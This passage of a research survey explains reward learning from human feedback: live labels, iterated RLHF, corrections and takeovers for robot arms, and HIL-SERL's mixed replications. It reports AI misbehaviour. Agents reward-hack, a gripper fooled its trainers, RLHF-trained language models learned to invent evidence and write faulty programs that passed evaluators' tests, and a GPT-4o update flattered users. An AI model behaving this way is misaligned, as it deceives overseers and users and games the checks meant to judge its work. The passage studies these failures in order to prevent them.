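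These reward models had learned from labels collected throughout a successful run, unlike those in the 2017 experiment with early labels. The labels still covered only a small part of one agent's behaviour. A new agent explores differently and can reach situations nobody has judged.

Imprecise timing is one source of loopholes. A comparison depends on the total reward over 25 steps, so the model can place the reward for an event slightly too early. Suppose it rewards the explorer for being next to the key instead of for picking it up. The total hardly changes for a clip in which the explorer takes the key, but an agent that waits beside the key collects the reward repeatedly. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned rewards matched the true ones less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and they blame this for some of the reward hacking.

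When labels are collected during training, the trainer can see such an exploit in the clips. If the agent spends a fifth of its play waiting beside the key, about two of the ten clips that the trainer sees per 100,000 steps late in training will show it. The trainer prefers clips in which the explorer scores, so the waiting clips lose those comparisons and the predicted reward for waiting falls. Even a tie with an uneventful clip lowers it, because the reward model had predicted that the waiting clip would win. Waiting then no longer brings the agent a high predicted reward.

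The correction is delayed. The simulated trainer answered after every 100,000 steps, but the contractors answered only about every six hours, or 1.2 million steps. Even with live labels, there were temporary periods when the predicted reward rose while the score fell, especially when the labels contained errors.

Ibarz and colleagues concluded that live feedback is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, uses their result to argue for live feedback but calls the experiments preliminary. That caution is justified, because the simulated trainer read the game's score and so could never mistake an exploit for good play. Each game also had only a few runs, and serious hacking appeared in three games. The agents were weak by today's standards, averaging less than a tenth of the tester's score in Montezuma's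 Revenge. A stronger agent might find loopholes faster than a trainer could close them, or find ones the trainer does not recognise.

### Does repeated labelling stop reward hacking in language models?

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the closest modern test. It trained a small language model in four rounds, each with new comparisons of the model's latest answers. A much larger reward model stood in for the human trainer and measured the true quality. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the language model moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distance. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some reward hacking remained.

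Restarting the language model from its original version in every round worked best. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead, it could not recover from earlier hacking. The Atari agents did recover, perhaps because their reward model changed 500 times during a run rather than four. Asghari and colleagues found that retraining after every 25,600 labels worked better than labelling only the original model's answers, and they note that the benefit grows as the interval shrinks.

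Retraining the reward model can also make the agent's outputs worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) simulates an agent whose outputs determine what the reward model learns next, but which does not account for this influence. The agent first approached the best output and then drifted away, even though the reward model kept receiving true scores for the agent's latest attempts. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model helped substantially.

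Their remedy penalises outputs whose predicted reward is likely to fall at the next update. They tested it on a language model with a billion parameters. Excluding ties, the model's answers beat those from ordinary retraining 63 per cent of the time when the penalty was computed from the simulated trainer's judgments, and 55 per cent when it was estimated from changes in the reward model.

The reward model in their small simulation learned from only the 50 most recent outputs, whereas the Atari system kept every label. Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of handling old labels and found that keeping every label worked best.

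Other methods try to learn more from fewer labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights existing labels to suit the language model's current answers, which improves the final result without collecting more labels. Reweighting cannot help with kinds of answers that no label covers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a hand-written reward that agents can hack. In each round, a simulated trainer compares the agent's behaviour with a reference policy's, and a network learns a correction to the reward. On benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The pairs resemble the automatically labelled pairs in Atari, but the trainer judges each one, so a poor reference policy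 should do less harm than a poor demonstrator.

All of these methods need sound feedback. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes experiments in which the observed reward includes a bonus for hacking. Freezing a reward model beforehand prevented hacking only when the model already captured the true reward. A model that kept training would have been no safer, because it would have learned to predict the bonus.

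A person who approves of an exploit has the same effect. In 2017, OpenAI's trainers kept rewarding a gripper that only appeared to hold its object, and language models can mislead people in subtler ways. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to check a program, compared with about five seconds for an Atari comparison. After RLHF with a reward model trained for the passage task, people accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41 per cent before. For wrong programs, the rate rose by 18 percentage points. The models barely became more accurate, but they learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. If these evaluators had been labelling live, they would have rewarded many of the exploits.

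OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI believes that the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited such behaviour. Before the launch, trials with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

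## What a correction says about the reward

A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee to a table. The person sitting there wants the mug lower and pushes the arm down. Most arms built to work beside people yield to a push and then return to their planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. An imitation method such as HG-DAgger would train the policy to copy the lower movement. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the push to update the robot's estimate of the reward. If the new estimate favours staying near the table, the arm can keep the mug low for the rest of the journey, and also over a second table where nobody has corrected it. The paper extends work by Bajcsy and the same co-authors from 2017 and 2018.

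### From a push to new weights

The reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a path, such as its length or how close the mug stays to the table. For a path τ,

R(τ) = θ₁·Φ₁(τ) + θ₂·Φ₂(τ) + …

where each Φ is the total of one feature along the path and each weight θ is how much the person cares about it. The designers choose the features and the robot learns the weights while it moves.

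1. The robot plans the path with the highest reward under its current weights and follows it, yielding if someone pushes.
2. When a person pushes, the software bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed.
3. It assumes that the person prefers the bent path to the planned one, and changes every weight by the rule θ ← θ + α·[Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)].
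4. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on with the task.

The rule follows, with some approximation, from the choice formula that Jeon and colleagues use. The new weights maximize the difference between the bent path's reward and the planned path's reward, minus a penalty for moving far from the robot's initial weights. A larger α weakens the penalty.

Suppose the features are closeness to the table and uprightness of the mug, both scaled from 0 to 1, with weights of 0 and 0.5. The planned path scores 0.2 for closeness and 0.9 for uprightness. The person's push raises closeness to 0.6 but also tilts the mug a little, so uprightness drops to 0.8. With α = 1, each weight changes by as much as its feature did, so the weight on closeness rises from 0 to 0.4 and the weight on uprightness falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The planned path had the higher reward under the old weights (0.45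 against 0.40), but the bent path has the higher reward under the new ones (0.56 against 0.44), so the arm plans a lower route.

Ten people who had never used the arm tested this on three faults, in which the arm let the cup tip, carried it too high, or passed over a laptop. Each run lasted 15 seconds, and the experimenters first showed everyone the desired path. The learning arm needed significantly less force and contact time than an arm that yielded and then returned to its plan, and it kept closer to the desired behaviour. On a seven-point scale, people rated its understanding of the task at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other arm, but they did not find it more predictable.

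### One feature at a time

In the example, the person accidentally lowered the weight on uprightness, which helps prevent spills. Such accidents are hard to avoid when pushing an arm with seven joints. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a second rule, which updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. Under this rule, the weight on closeness still rises to 0.4, but the weight on uprightness stays at 0.5. In simulation, a person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body by accident had to correct the arm during an average of 3.6 timesteps under this rule, compared with 5.2 when every weight changed.

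Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. When the cup's height and angle were both wrong, updating one feature at a time gave more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, it preserved the angle's weight better but learned the height's weight less well. This may be because the arm learns nothing about height from a push that tilts the cup more than it lowers it. In both tasks, updating one feature at a time made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and people reported having less to undo, although they knew which rule the arm was using. The time and force they used for corrections did not differ significantly between the rules.

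### RLIF: a penalty for needing a takeover

Both rules assume that the person's push improves the path. A trainer may see that something is wrong without being able to fix it, and the *Q-OIL* study found that real corrections are often poor. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) bases its reward only on when the trainer takes over. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for a policy that minimises takeovers. It also learns from what happened while the trainer was in control, but treats this as further experience rather than as actions to copy.

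If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, HG-DAgger would train the car to brake hard there too. RLIF instead penalizes the step before the braking, and the action values carry the penalty back to earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads to a single takeover ten steps later has a return of about −0.90. If slowing down earlier avoids the takeover, its return is 0, so the car learns to slow down earlier.

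The trainer no longer has to act well, but must choose the right moments to step in. Luo and colleagues model this with a simulated trainer that controls the robot with a policy and judges actions with a separate value function, so it can be much better at judging than at controlling. The trainer intervenes with 95 per cent probability when its next action has a higher value than the agent's by more than a set margin, and with 5 per cent probability otherwise.

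Under this model, Luo and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For DAgger, the main term is the shortfall of the trainer's control. For RLIF, it is the smaller of that shortfall and the shortfall of the policy behind the trainer's judgment. If the trainer's control falls 40 points short of the best policy and the policy behind their judgment falls 5 points short, the main term is 40 for DAgger and 5 for RLIF.

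The simulated tests used a robot hand that turns a pen and two walking or hopping robots, with trainers of varying skill. A score of 100 matches a strong reference policy.

| Task | Trainer's own level | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random moments | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
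| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF came first in eight of the nine combinations of task and trainer that Luo and colleagues tried. The exception was Walker with the strongest trainer, where HG-DAgger with takeovers at random moments scored highest, at 113. RLIF's advantage was largest with weak trainers, whom HG-DAgger can only copy. Random timing usually hurt RLIF badly when the trainer was weak, which suggests that the timing carried the information. RLIF still scored 75 on Hopper with random timing, however, so something else was helping there. When Luo and colleagues made the trainer's judgment less accurate, the final policies got worse.

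They also had a person supervise a real arm with a 3D mouse. Working from camera images, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded in every test after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computing. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success in seven rounds. Nobody had to write a reward for either task, which would have been especially hard for the cloth.

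The penalty can itself lead to reward hacking. An arm that hovers in mid-air gets a return of 0, the highest possible, unless the trainer also takes over when the arm is idle. As with EIL, any fault the trainer doesn't correct counts as acceptable.

### Six forms of feedback under the same conditions

Researchers have mostly tested pushes and takeovers against methods that use the same kind of feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from six kinds of feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* and compared the resulting agents. A program produced all the feedback, using clips of up to 50 steps from agents at various stages of training.

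| Feedback | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, according to the clip's true return |
| Comparison | The clip with the higher return wins, and near-ties are dropped |
| Correction | An expert agent restarts from the clip's first state, and its version ranks above the original if its return is higher |
| Demonstration | An expert agent's clip ranks above random behaviour |
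| Description | A group of similar states and actions gets the average of its true rewards |
| Comparison of descriptions | The group with the higher average reward wins |

For each kind of feedback, the reward model learned from 10,000 items and then stayed fixed while a new agent trained on it. This is passive reward modelling, so the study tests how informative the feedback is, not whether giving it live helps. The ten tasks included simulated walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving.

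Reward models trained on ratings, comparisons or descriptions matched the true reward closely in the walking tasks. Those trained on corrections or demonstrations matched it much less well, yet they often produced good agents. On a simulated humanoid, some agents came close to the expert's level even though their reward model correlated poorly with the true reward, particularly when the model was trained on demonstrations. On the four-legged Ant, the correlation was high but the agents were mediocre.

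A reward model learns from a correction how an expert's behaviour differs from a learner's, not what the reward is at each step. It may therefore reward lifting a misplaced plug off the plate, which is wrong as an estimate of the immediate reward but useful for guiding the agent. For the same reason, a reward model's accuracy on stored clips does not reliably predict how well an agent trained with it will perform.

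No kind of feedback was best on every task. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, demonstrations did best on a swimming robot, and other kinds matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks. Metz and colleagues also added noise to the feedback. Ratings and comparisons then lost the most agreement with the true reward, while descriptions lost little. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise stops the model from relying on pairs of clips that are nearly the same.

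The strong result for descriptions should be discounted somewhat, because each description gave the model the true average reward of a small region, and nobody could supply 10,000 such averages. The corrections were also idealised, because the program discarded any that failed to improve the return. Comparing equal numbers of items also leaves out the extra time a person would need to correct a clip instead of rating it.

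### Corrections that offset a flawed reward

Engineers can often write a reward that covers part of a task. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combine such a reward with occasional corrections, expecting the two to be wrong in different places. One of their driving tasks has a reward of −1 for a crash and 0 for everything else, so a car that drives slowly behind the traffic gets a perfect score. In their Atari games, the agent sees only whether each reward is positive or negative. In Hero, rescuing a miner therefore counts the same as shooting a creature, although the game awards 1,000 points for the rescue and 50 for the shooting.

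Their algorithm, ICoPro, repeats three steps.

1. The agent plays, and the software shows the trainer short clips. In each clip, the trainer can pick one moment and name a better action.
2. Supervised learning raises the values of the corrected actions, using the imitation loss that Ibarz and colleagues applied to demonstrations. It stops once the trainer's action has the highest value in 98 per cent of the corrected states.
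3. The agent trains on the flawed reward, while the same loss keeps the corrected actions on top. In states without a correction, the loss favours whatever action a recent version of the agent preferred, which steadies training and reduces the number of labels needed.

The trainer corrected at most 1 per cent of the agent's steps. The table gives average scores with a simulated trainer. The corrections-only method is an adapted version of HG-DAgger.

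| Game | Corrections | Trainer | Flawed reward only | Corrections only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2,000 | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Seaquest | 8,000 | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Hero | 16,000 | 26,866 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 8,000 | 3,540 | 1,774 | 3,052 | 3,188 |

In Boxing, training with 500 corrections worked about as well on average as training with 2,000, though the results varied more between runs. The method also worked when up to a quarter of the corrections were random actions. In Seaquest, the agent scored higher than its trainer.

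Jiang and colleagues then collected 500 corrections from people for each of two tasks. When trained on both the corrections and the crash-only reward, the car learned to overtake at high speed, which it never learned from that reward alone. It still crashed in 22 per cent of runs, compared with 41 per cent for a policy cloned from the same corrections. In Pong, the combination won by about eight points on average, while the cloned policy lost by eleven. These tests are small, but they matter because the simulated trainer had an advantage over people. It used its own action values to find and correct the moment in each clip when the agent's choice fell furthest short of the best action, whereas a person has to find that moment by eye.

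ICoPro's corrections change the agent's action values but not the reward. A new agent trained on the same reward would therefore learn the same faults and need correcting again. The method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoids this by learning a correction to the reward itself.

### One push fits many rewards

The main objection to inferring a reward from corrections is that a correction rarely shows why the person made it. Someone who pushes a robot arm carrying a mug away from a laptop also moves the mug away from the phone beside the laptop, and perhaps towards their own elbow. If they were protecting the phone but the robot learns to avoid laptops, it won't know to keep the mug away from the phone once the laptop is gone.

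The weighted sum makes the problem precise. If the robot knows only that the bent path is better, the true weights must satisfy

θ · [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)] > 0

For the push that lowered the mug and tilted it slightly, this becomes 0.4·θ(closeness) − 0.1·θ(uprightness) > 0. Any weights satisfy the condition if the weight on closeness is more than a quarter of the weight on uprightness. The push is therefore consistent with someone who doesn't care about spills at all, or someone who cares three times as much about spills as about height. The condition rules out only half of the possible directions for the weights, regardless of the number of features. The update rule still produces a single set of weights, which depends on the initial weights and on α.

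More pushes in varied situations narrow the range of plausible weights but take more of the person's time. Until then, the robot could keep track of every plausible set of weights and its probability. Losey and colleagues found in simulation that this learned faster than a single estimate, but they could run it only on a simple problem in which the unknown weight had two possible values. Updating one feature at a time removes some of the ambiguity by assuming that the person meant to change only one thing, so it makes mistakes when they meant to change two at once. RLIF does not require the trainer's reason for stepping in, but it has to find by trial which changes prevent the next takeover, and this leads to further takeovers.

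None of these replies helps if the real reason for a correction is missing from the robot's list of features. If an arm has no feature for phones, it will attribute every push meant to protect a phone to some other feature, and further pushes may only reinforce the mistake. Losey and colleagues assume that the list is complete, and their experiments used no more than three features, all easy to understand.

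### Corrections in words

A person can often give the reason for a correction in a few words. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines a push on the robot with a remark made at the same time. A language model interprets the remark knowing which features the push changed, and the robot updates its weights from both. The push changes the path, and the remark helps identify which part of the change mattered. *QuickLAP* is designed for a push and a remark together, and leaves remarks on their own for future work.

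*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University that uses language to repair the list of features itself. The paper makes the ambiguity argument about demonstrations, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a push, which shows much less of the task. When someone tells the robot not to spill coffee on their laptop, a language model performs three operations.

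1. It adds a missing feature, here the distance to the laptop, and writes the code that computes it.
2. It generalises features that are too specific, so that the distance to the laptop becomes the distance to any electronic device.
3. It removes features that don't matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations and plans a new path. In seven grid-world tests, scored from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best), FLEX scored 0.91 in one and at least 0.99 in the others. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing one was too specific. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once produced scores from 0.64 to 0.99. On a simulated arm that received five corrections in a row, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two. The other methods got worse as irrelevant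 features accumulated.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections in one-hour sessions. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding side effects. They rated it significantly higher than a method that only removes features for understanding their intent, but not for the other two. Participants watched a simulated arm and described a preference that the experimenters had given them, so the study tested whether people can put a known goal into words. In a separate test, FLEX learned the intended rewards from the same typed corrections, which are quick to provide, but it also needed expert demonstrations, which were recorded on a real arm.

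Verbal feedback is also incomplete. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences, such as keeping liquids away from electronics, but fails for personal or surprising ones. FLEX also doesn't account for how strong a preference is. If someone asks the robot to stay even further from the laptop, FLEX checks that distance to the laptop is on its list but leaves the weight unchanged, whereas physically pushing the robot away from the laptop would have raised it.

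## HIL-SERL: human takeovers during robot reinforcement learning

RLIF learned from the timing of takeovers and treated the trainer's own movements as ordinary experience. Two of its developers, Jianlan Luo and Sergey Levine, then built a system at the University of California, Berkeley, that relies much more on those movements. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) describes this system, HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), which trains real robot arms from camera images while an operator stands ready to take over. An earlier version, SERL, used demonstrations but no corrections.

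### A training run, step by step

1. An operator steers the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions, and presses a button when the task is complete. In about five minutes this yields roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of everything else.
2. A neural network learns to tell the two apart. From then on it supplies the reward, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for needless gripper movements.
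3. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
4. The robot attempts the task with its current policy, choosing a movement ten times a second. The operator takes over if the arm gets stuck or is heading for a position it can't recover from, and then hands control back.
5. The software stores the robot's own steps in a second buffer, and the steps from takeovers in both.
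6. Meanwhile, a separate process trains the policy on batches drawn half from each buffer, and regularly sends the robot the new version.

The last three steps continue until the robot succeeds without help. A low-level controller limits how hard the arm can press, so that exploration doesn't damage the parts.

Drawing equally from the two buffers gives the human data far more weight than its share of the experience. Twenty ten-second demonstrations contain 2,000 steps in total, while the robot collected 32,000 steps while learning to insert a memory card. If the operator had never taken over, by the end training would have used each demonstration step 16 times as often as each robot step.

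### What the system learns from people

The reward model in HIL-SERL is the success classifier, whose examples people label before training starts. Takeovers do not change it. RLIF penalises takeovers, but HIL-SERL does not, and it rewards a takeover only if it ends with the task complete. Takeovers therefore teach the robot nothing new about what people want, but they guide exploration towards states it would rarely reach alone and supply actions that work from the positions where it gets stuck.

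A fixed classifier can be wrong. Luo and colleagues report accuracy above 95 per cent, but a ten-second attempt produces 100 moments to classify, and one false "success" is enough to reward a failure. They added examples of confusing cases where necessary. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites the Berkeley work to warn that such a classifier can still make many mistakes once the robot begins to explore. In their system, SiLRI, the operator corrects a wrong classification with a foot pedal during training and the classifier learns from the correction, so the reward model is interactive too.

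### Using human and robot actions together

Some reinforcement learning algorithms judge a policy by the results of its own recent actions. A takeover would mislead them, because the operator's success would count as the policy's. HIL-SERL uses an off-policy algorithm, RLPD, which can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. For each stored step, it trains a network called the critic to move its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

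r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state that followed and a′ is an action the current policy would choose there.

Suppose the arm is pressing a plug against the plate beside the socket, and the operator lifts the plug off. The reward is 0. If the critic values the policy's own next move from the new position at 0.8 and the discount factor γ is 0.97, the critic's target for lifting is 0.97 × 0.8, or about 0.78. The target would be the same if the robot had lifted the plug by chance, because the calculation uses only the result of the action and what the policy would do next. The policy then shifts towards actions the critic rates highly, so an operator's good movement influences the policy through this rating, and the policy need not copy a poor one.

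This also lets the system keep learning from steps taken by older versions of the policy, which matters because each attempt takes a real arm several seconds.

### Twelve tasks at 100 per cent

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which imitates corrections instead of using them for reinforcement learning. Both methods had the same number of demonstrations and attempts, and the operators tried to keep the number of takeovers similar. Corrections are impractical for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, so for those tasks they compared HIL-SERL with policies cloned from 50 and 200 demonstrations. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 tests of every task in the table.

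| Task | Training, hours | Imitation, success | Imitation, seconds per attempt | HIL-SERL, seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Install solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and insert USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clip cable | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit first shelf side | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Fit second shelf side | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
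| Fit shelf top | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Assemble car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Hand over object | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit timing belt | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip out Jenga block | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
| Flip object in pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

On average, HIL-SERL succeeded about twice as often as imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but the timing belt, which two arms have to thread over pulleys while adjusting a tensioner, took six. A policy that succeeds in all 100 tests could still fail up to about 3 per cent of the time. When the researchers chained the three shelf policies together, HIL-SERL completed the whole shelf in all ten attempts, while imitation completed it in one of ten.

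The training hours approximate the operator's time, since someone has to watch throughout, but the arm moves for much less of that time. At ten steps a second, the 32,000 steps for the memory card task took 53 of the 90 minutes. In the Jenga task, the arm moved for only 17 of the 75 minutes, because a person had to reset the tower after every attempt. That person also judged each attempt, in place of a classifier.

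### Training without the takeovers

Luo and colleagues retrained the robot on three of the tasks to separate the effects of demonstrations and corrections. Without either, it never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations, ten times the usual number, but no corrections, it succeeded in 48 per cent of tests with the memory card, 0 per cent with the dashboard and 100 per cent when flipping the object. The extra demonstrations therefore could not replace corrections in the two assembly tasks. Demonstrations alone were enough for flipping the object, which is a brief, practised movement with little room for correction.

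IBRL, which takes some actions from a cloned policy and others from reinforcement learning, also had 200 demonstrations. Its success rate was 75 per cent on the memory card task but 0 per cent on the dashboard task, where cloning was already weak.

Operators took over often at first, then less often and for shorter periods. In the tasks where they gave corrections, the intervention rate eventually reached 0 per cent, and final tests without an operator confirmed that the robot no longer needed help. With HG-DAgger, the intervention rate did not fall consistently.

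### Faster than the trainer

The discount factor in HIL-SERL favours improving on the operator's movements, because a reward is worth more the sooner it arrives. Inserting a memory card took an average of 83 steps with imitation and 48 with HIL-SERL. With γ at 0.97, a reward 83 steps away is worth 0.08 now, and one 48 steps away is worth 0.23. An agent trained for return will therefore drop a pause or a detour if the task still succeeds without it. HG-DAgger doesn't reward such improvements. Its training loss treats the operator's action as correct, so the agent also learns any hesitation in the corrections.

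In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) deliberately used a clumsy 99-step demonstration to train a robot to insert a plug, with software guiding the robot in place of an operator. The first version of the policy to succeed in all 50 tests needed 54 steps.

Practice also makes the robot more reliable. Luo and colleagues mapped the arm's positions while it learned to insert the memory card, and the positions formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot. The robot had tried many slightly wrong movements around the route to the slot and learned which ones still led to success. HG-DAgger's positions stayed more scattered. Some of the finished policies could also recover from deliberate disturbances. When someone forced the grippers open during the dashboard task, for example, the arms picked the part up again and carried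 on.

All this depends on a reward classifier that identifies success correctly. The robot can learn to move better than the operator, but it is still trained to reach whatever the classifier labels as a finished task.

### ReF-HIL: the same method on another robot

In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University published a much less favourable comparison in *ReF-HIL*. They adapted the public code for HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger and SiLRI to their own robot arm and compared all three with a new method. Every method started from the same 20 demonstrations and had the same cameras, controls and range of starting positions. The table shows how often each final policy succeeded in 60 tests without human help.

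| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Install a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick up and insert a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Route two cable branches | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

HIL-SERL did worse than HG-DAgger on every task, the reverse of the Berkeley result. The reported margins of error cover only repeated tests of a finished policy, so they don't show how much the results might vary between training runs. But a gap of 70 percentage points on two tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

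Other groups' results lie in between. Zhao and colleagues tested HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger 15 times on each of four tasks. HIL-SERL closed a bin in 93 per cent of tests, picked up a spoon in 47 per cent, pushed a T-shaped block into place in 27 per cent, and never hung a decorative knot on a hook. HG-DAgger scored 93, 87, 53 and 53 per cent on the same tasks. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), HIL-SERL averaged 58 per cent over five tasks, from 85 per cent for pressing to 10 per cent for assembly. Liu, Yu and colleagues, however, trained it to succeed in 50 out of 50 tests on each of their six tasks, in 6 to 70 minutes.

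All these papers propose competing methods, and researchers usually know how to tune their own system better than someone else's. The same caution applies to HG-DAgger's scores in the original paper.

### Room to explore, time and operators

The differences follow the size of the space the robot has to explore. Liu, Yu and colleagues, who had the best results, did not vary the scene in that comparison. The Berkeley tasks varied the starting position by at most 8 centimetres, and three of them did not vary it at all. Zhao and colleagues let objects move by up to 30 centimetres in each direction and left rotation unrestricted. They say this is why HG-DAgger did better early in training, since reinforcement learning has to explore the extra space while imitation copies the human directly.

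*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation, with an arm that had to pick up a square nut and fit it over a peg. HIL-SERL's final success rate was 94 per cent with a narrow range of starting positions and 2 per cent with a broad one. With the broad range, the operator spent 7.9 hours on the task. Towards the end, attempts with help succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time, but the policy alone hardly improved. The paper's own method reached 86 per cent with the broad range, so the task can be learned despite the wide variation. That method retrains in rounds and concentrates on starting positions where the robot has failed or that it has not yet tried.

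Short training times probably contributed to the poor scores in *ReF-HIL*, where runs lasted roughly an hour or less. The Berkeley team's most similar task, picking up and inserting a USB plug, took 2.5 hours of training. But more time isn't always enough. In the comparison by Liu, Liu and colleagues, HIL-SERL trained for 143 minutes on the assembly task where it scored 10 per cent.

Operator skill is harder to assess. The researchers in the original study ran the experiments themselves and knew the system well. Poorly timed corrections might explain the *ReF-HIL* results, but clumsy ones alone cannot, because HG-DAgger, which only imitates the operator, reached 87 and 77 per cent on the first two tasks. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise making specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore. They warn that repeatedly guiding it all the way to success early in training inflates the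 critic's estimates. Correcting every small error, which suits HG-DAgger, may therefore work badly for HIL-SERL.

Zhao and colleagues also found timing critical, and wrote rules for their operators:

1. Complete the first three to five attempts by hand.
2. After that, when the robot goes badly off course, let it explore until time runs out.
3. If it goes wrong twice at the same place, step in earlier on the next attempt.
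4. After five failures in a row, give a full demonstration.

HIL-SERL still did poorly on several of their tasks, so good timing does not make up for a large space. They also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one on the block-pushing task, but only for HG-DAgger and SiLRI, and HG-DAgger's results depended more on the operator. None of these studies ran that comparison for HIL-SERL.

The simulated nut task suggests that early takeovers can do harm. On the version with narrow starting positions, Ankile and colleagues tried three styles of taking over from the first step. After 12 operator hours in total, none had produced a policy that succeeded in more than 8 per cent of tests, while a run with demonstrations but no operator had reached 26 per cent. When the operator joined only after the robot had begun to succeed, the policy reached 80 per cent after 210,000 steps instead of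 250,000. Each result comes from one run, and a software fault affected some of the early takeovers, though the session without the fault also failed. These results conflict with the Berkeley advice to intervene most at the start, and with the dashboard result, where the robot learned nothing without corrections. Takeovers may be necessary when the robot would never succeed alone, but get in the way when it soon would.

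The interface can also prevent operators from giving good corrections. *HiFun* (2026), a study of robot hands with fingers, has no HIL-SERL result for some settings because operators controlling the arm and hand directly could not correct the robot reliably.

### Credit for the mistake before a takeover

The later papers also attribute problems to the way HIL-SERL learns from a takeover. Suppose the robot presses the plug against the plate, and the operator lifts it, inserts it and earns the reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that some of the value then spreads back to the mistake. In principle the critic's update guards against this, because it uses the value of the action the policy would take next, and a policy that keeps pressing earns nothing. Early in training, however, the only recorded success from that position is the operator's, and a neural network may give the policy's action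 a similar value to the operator's. The robot can then learn that pressing the plate is a step towards success.

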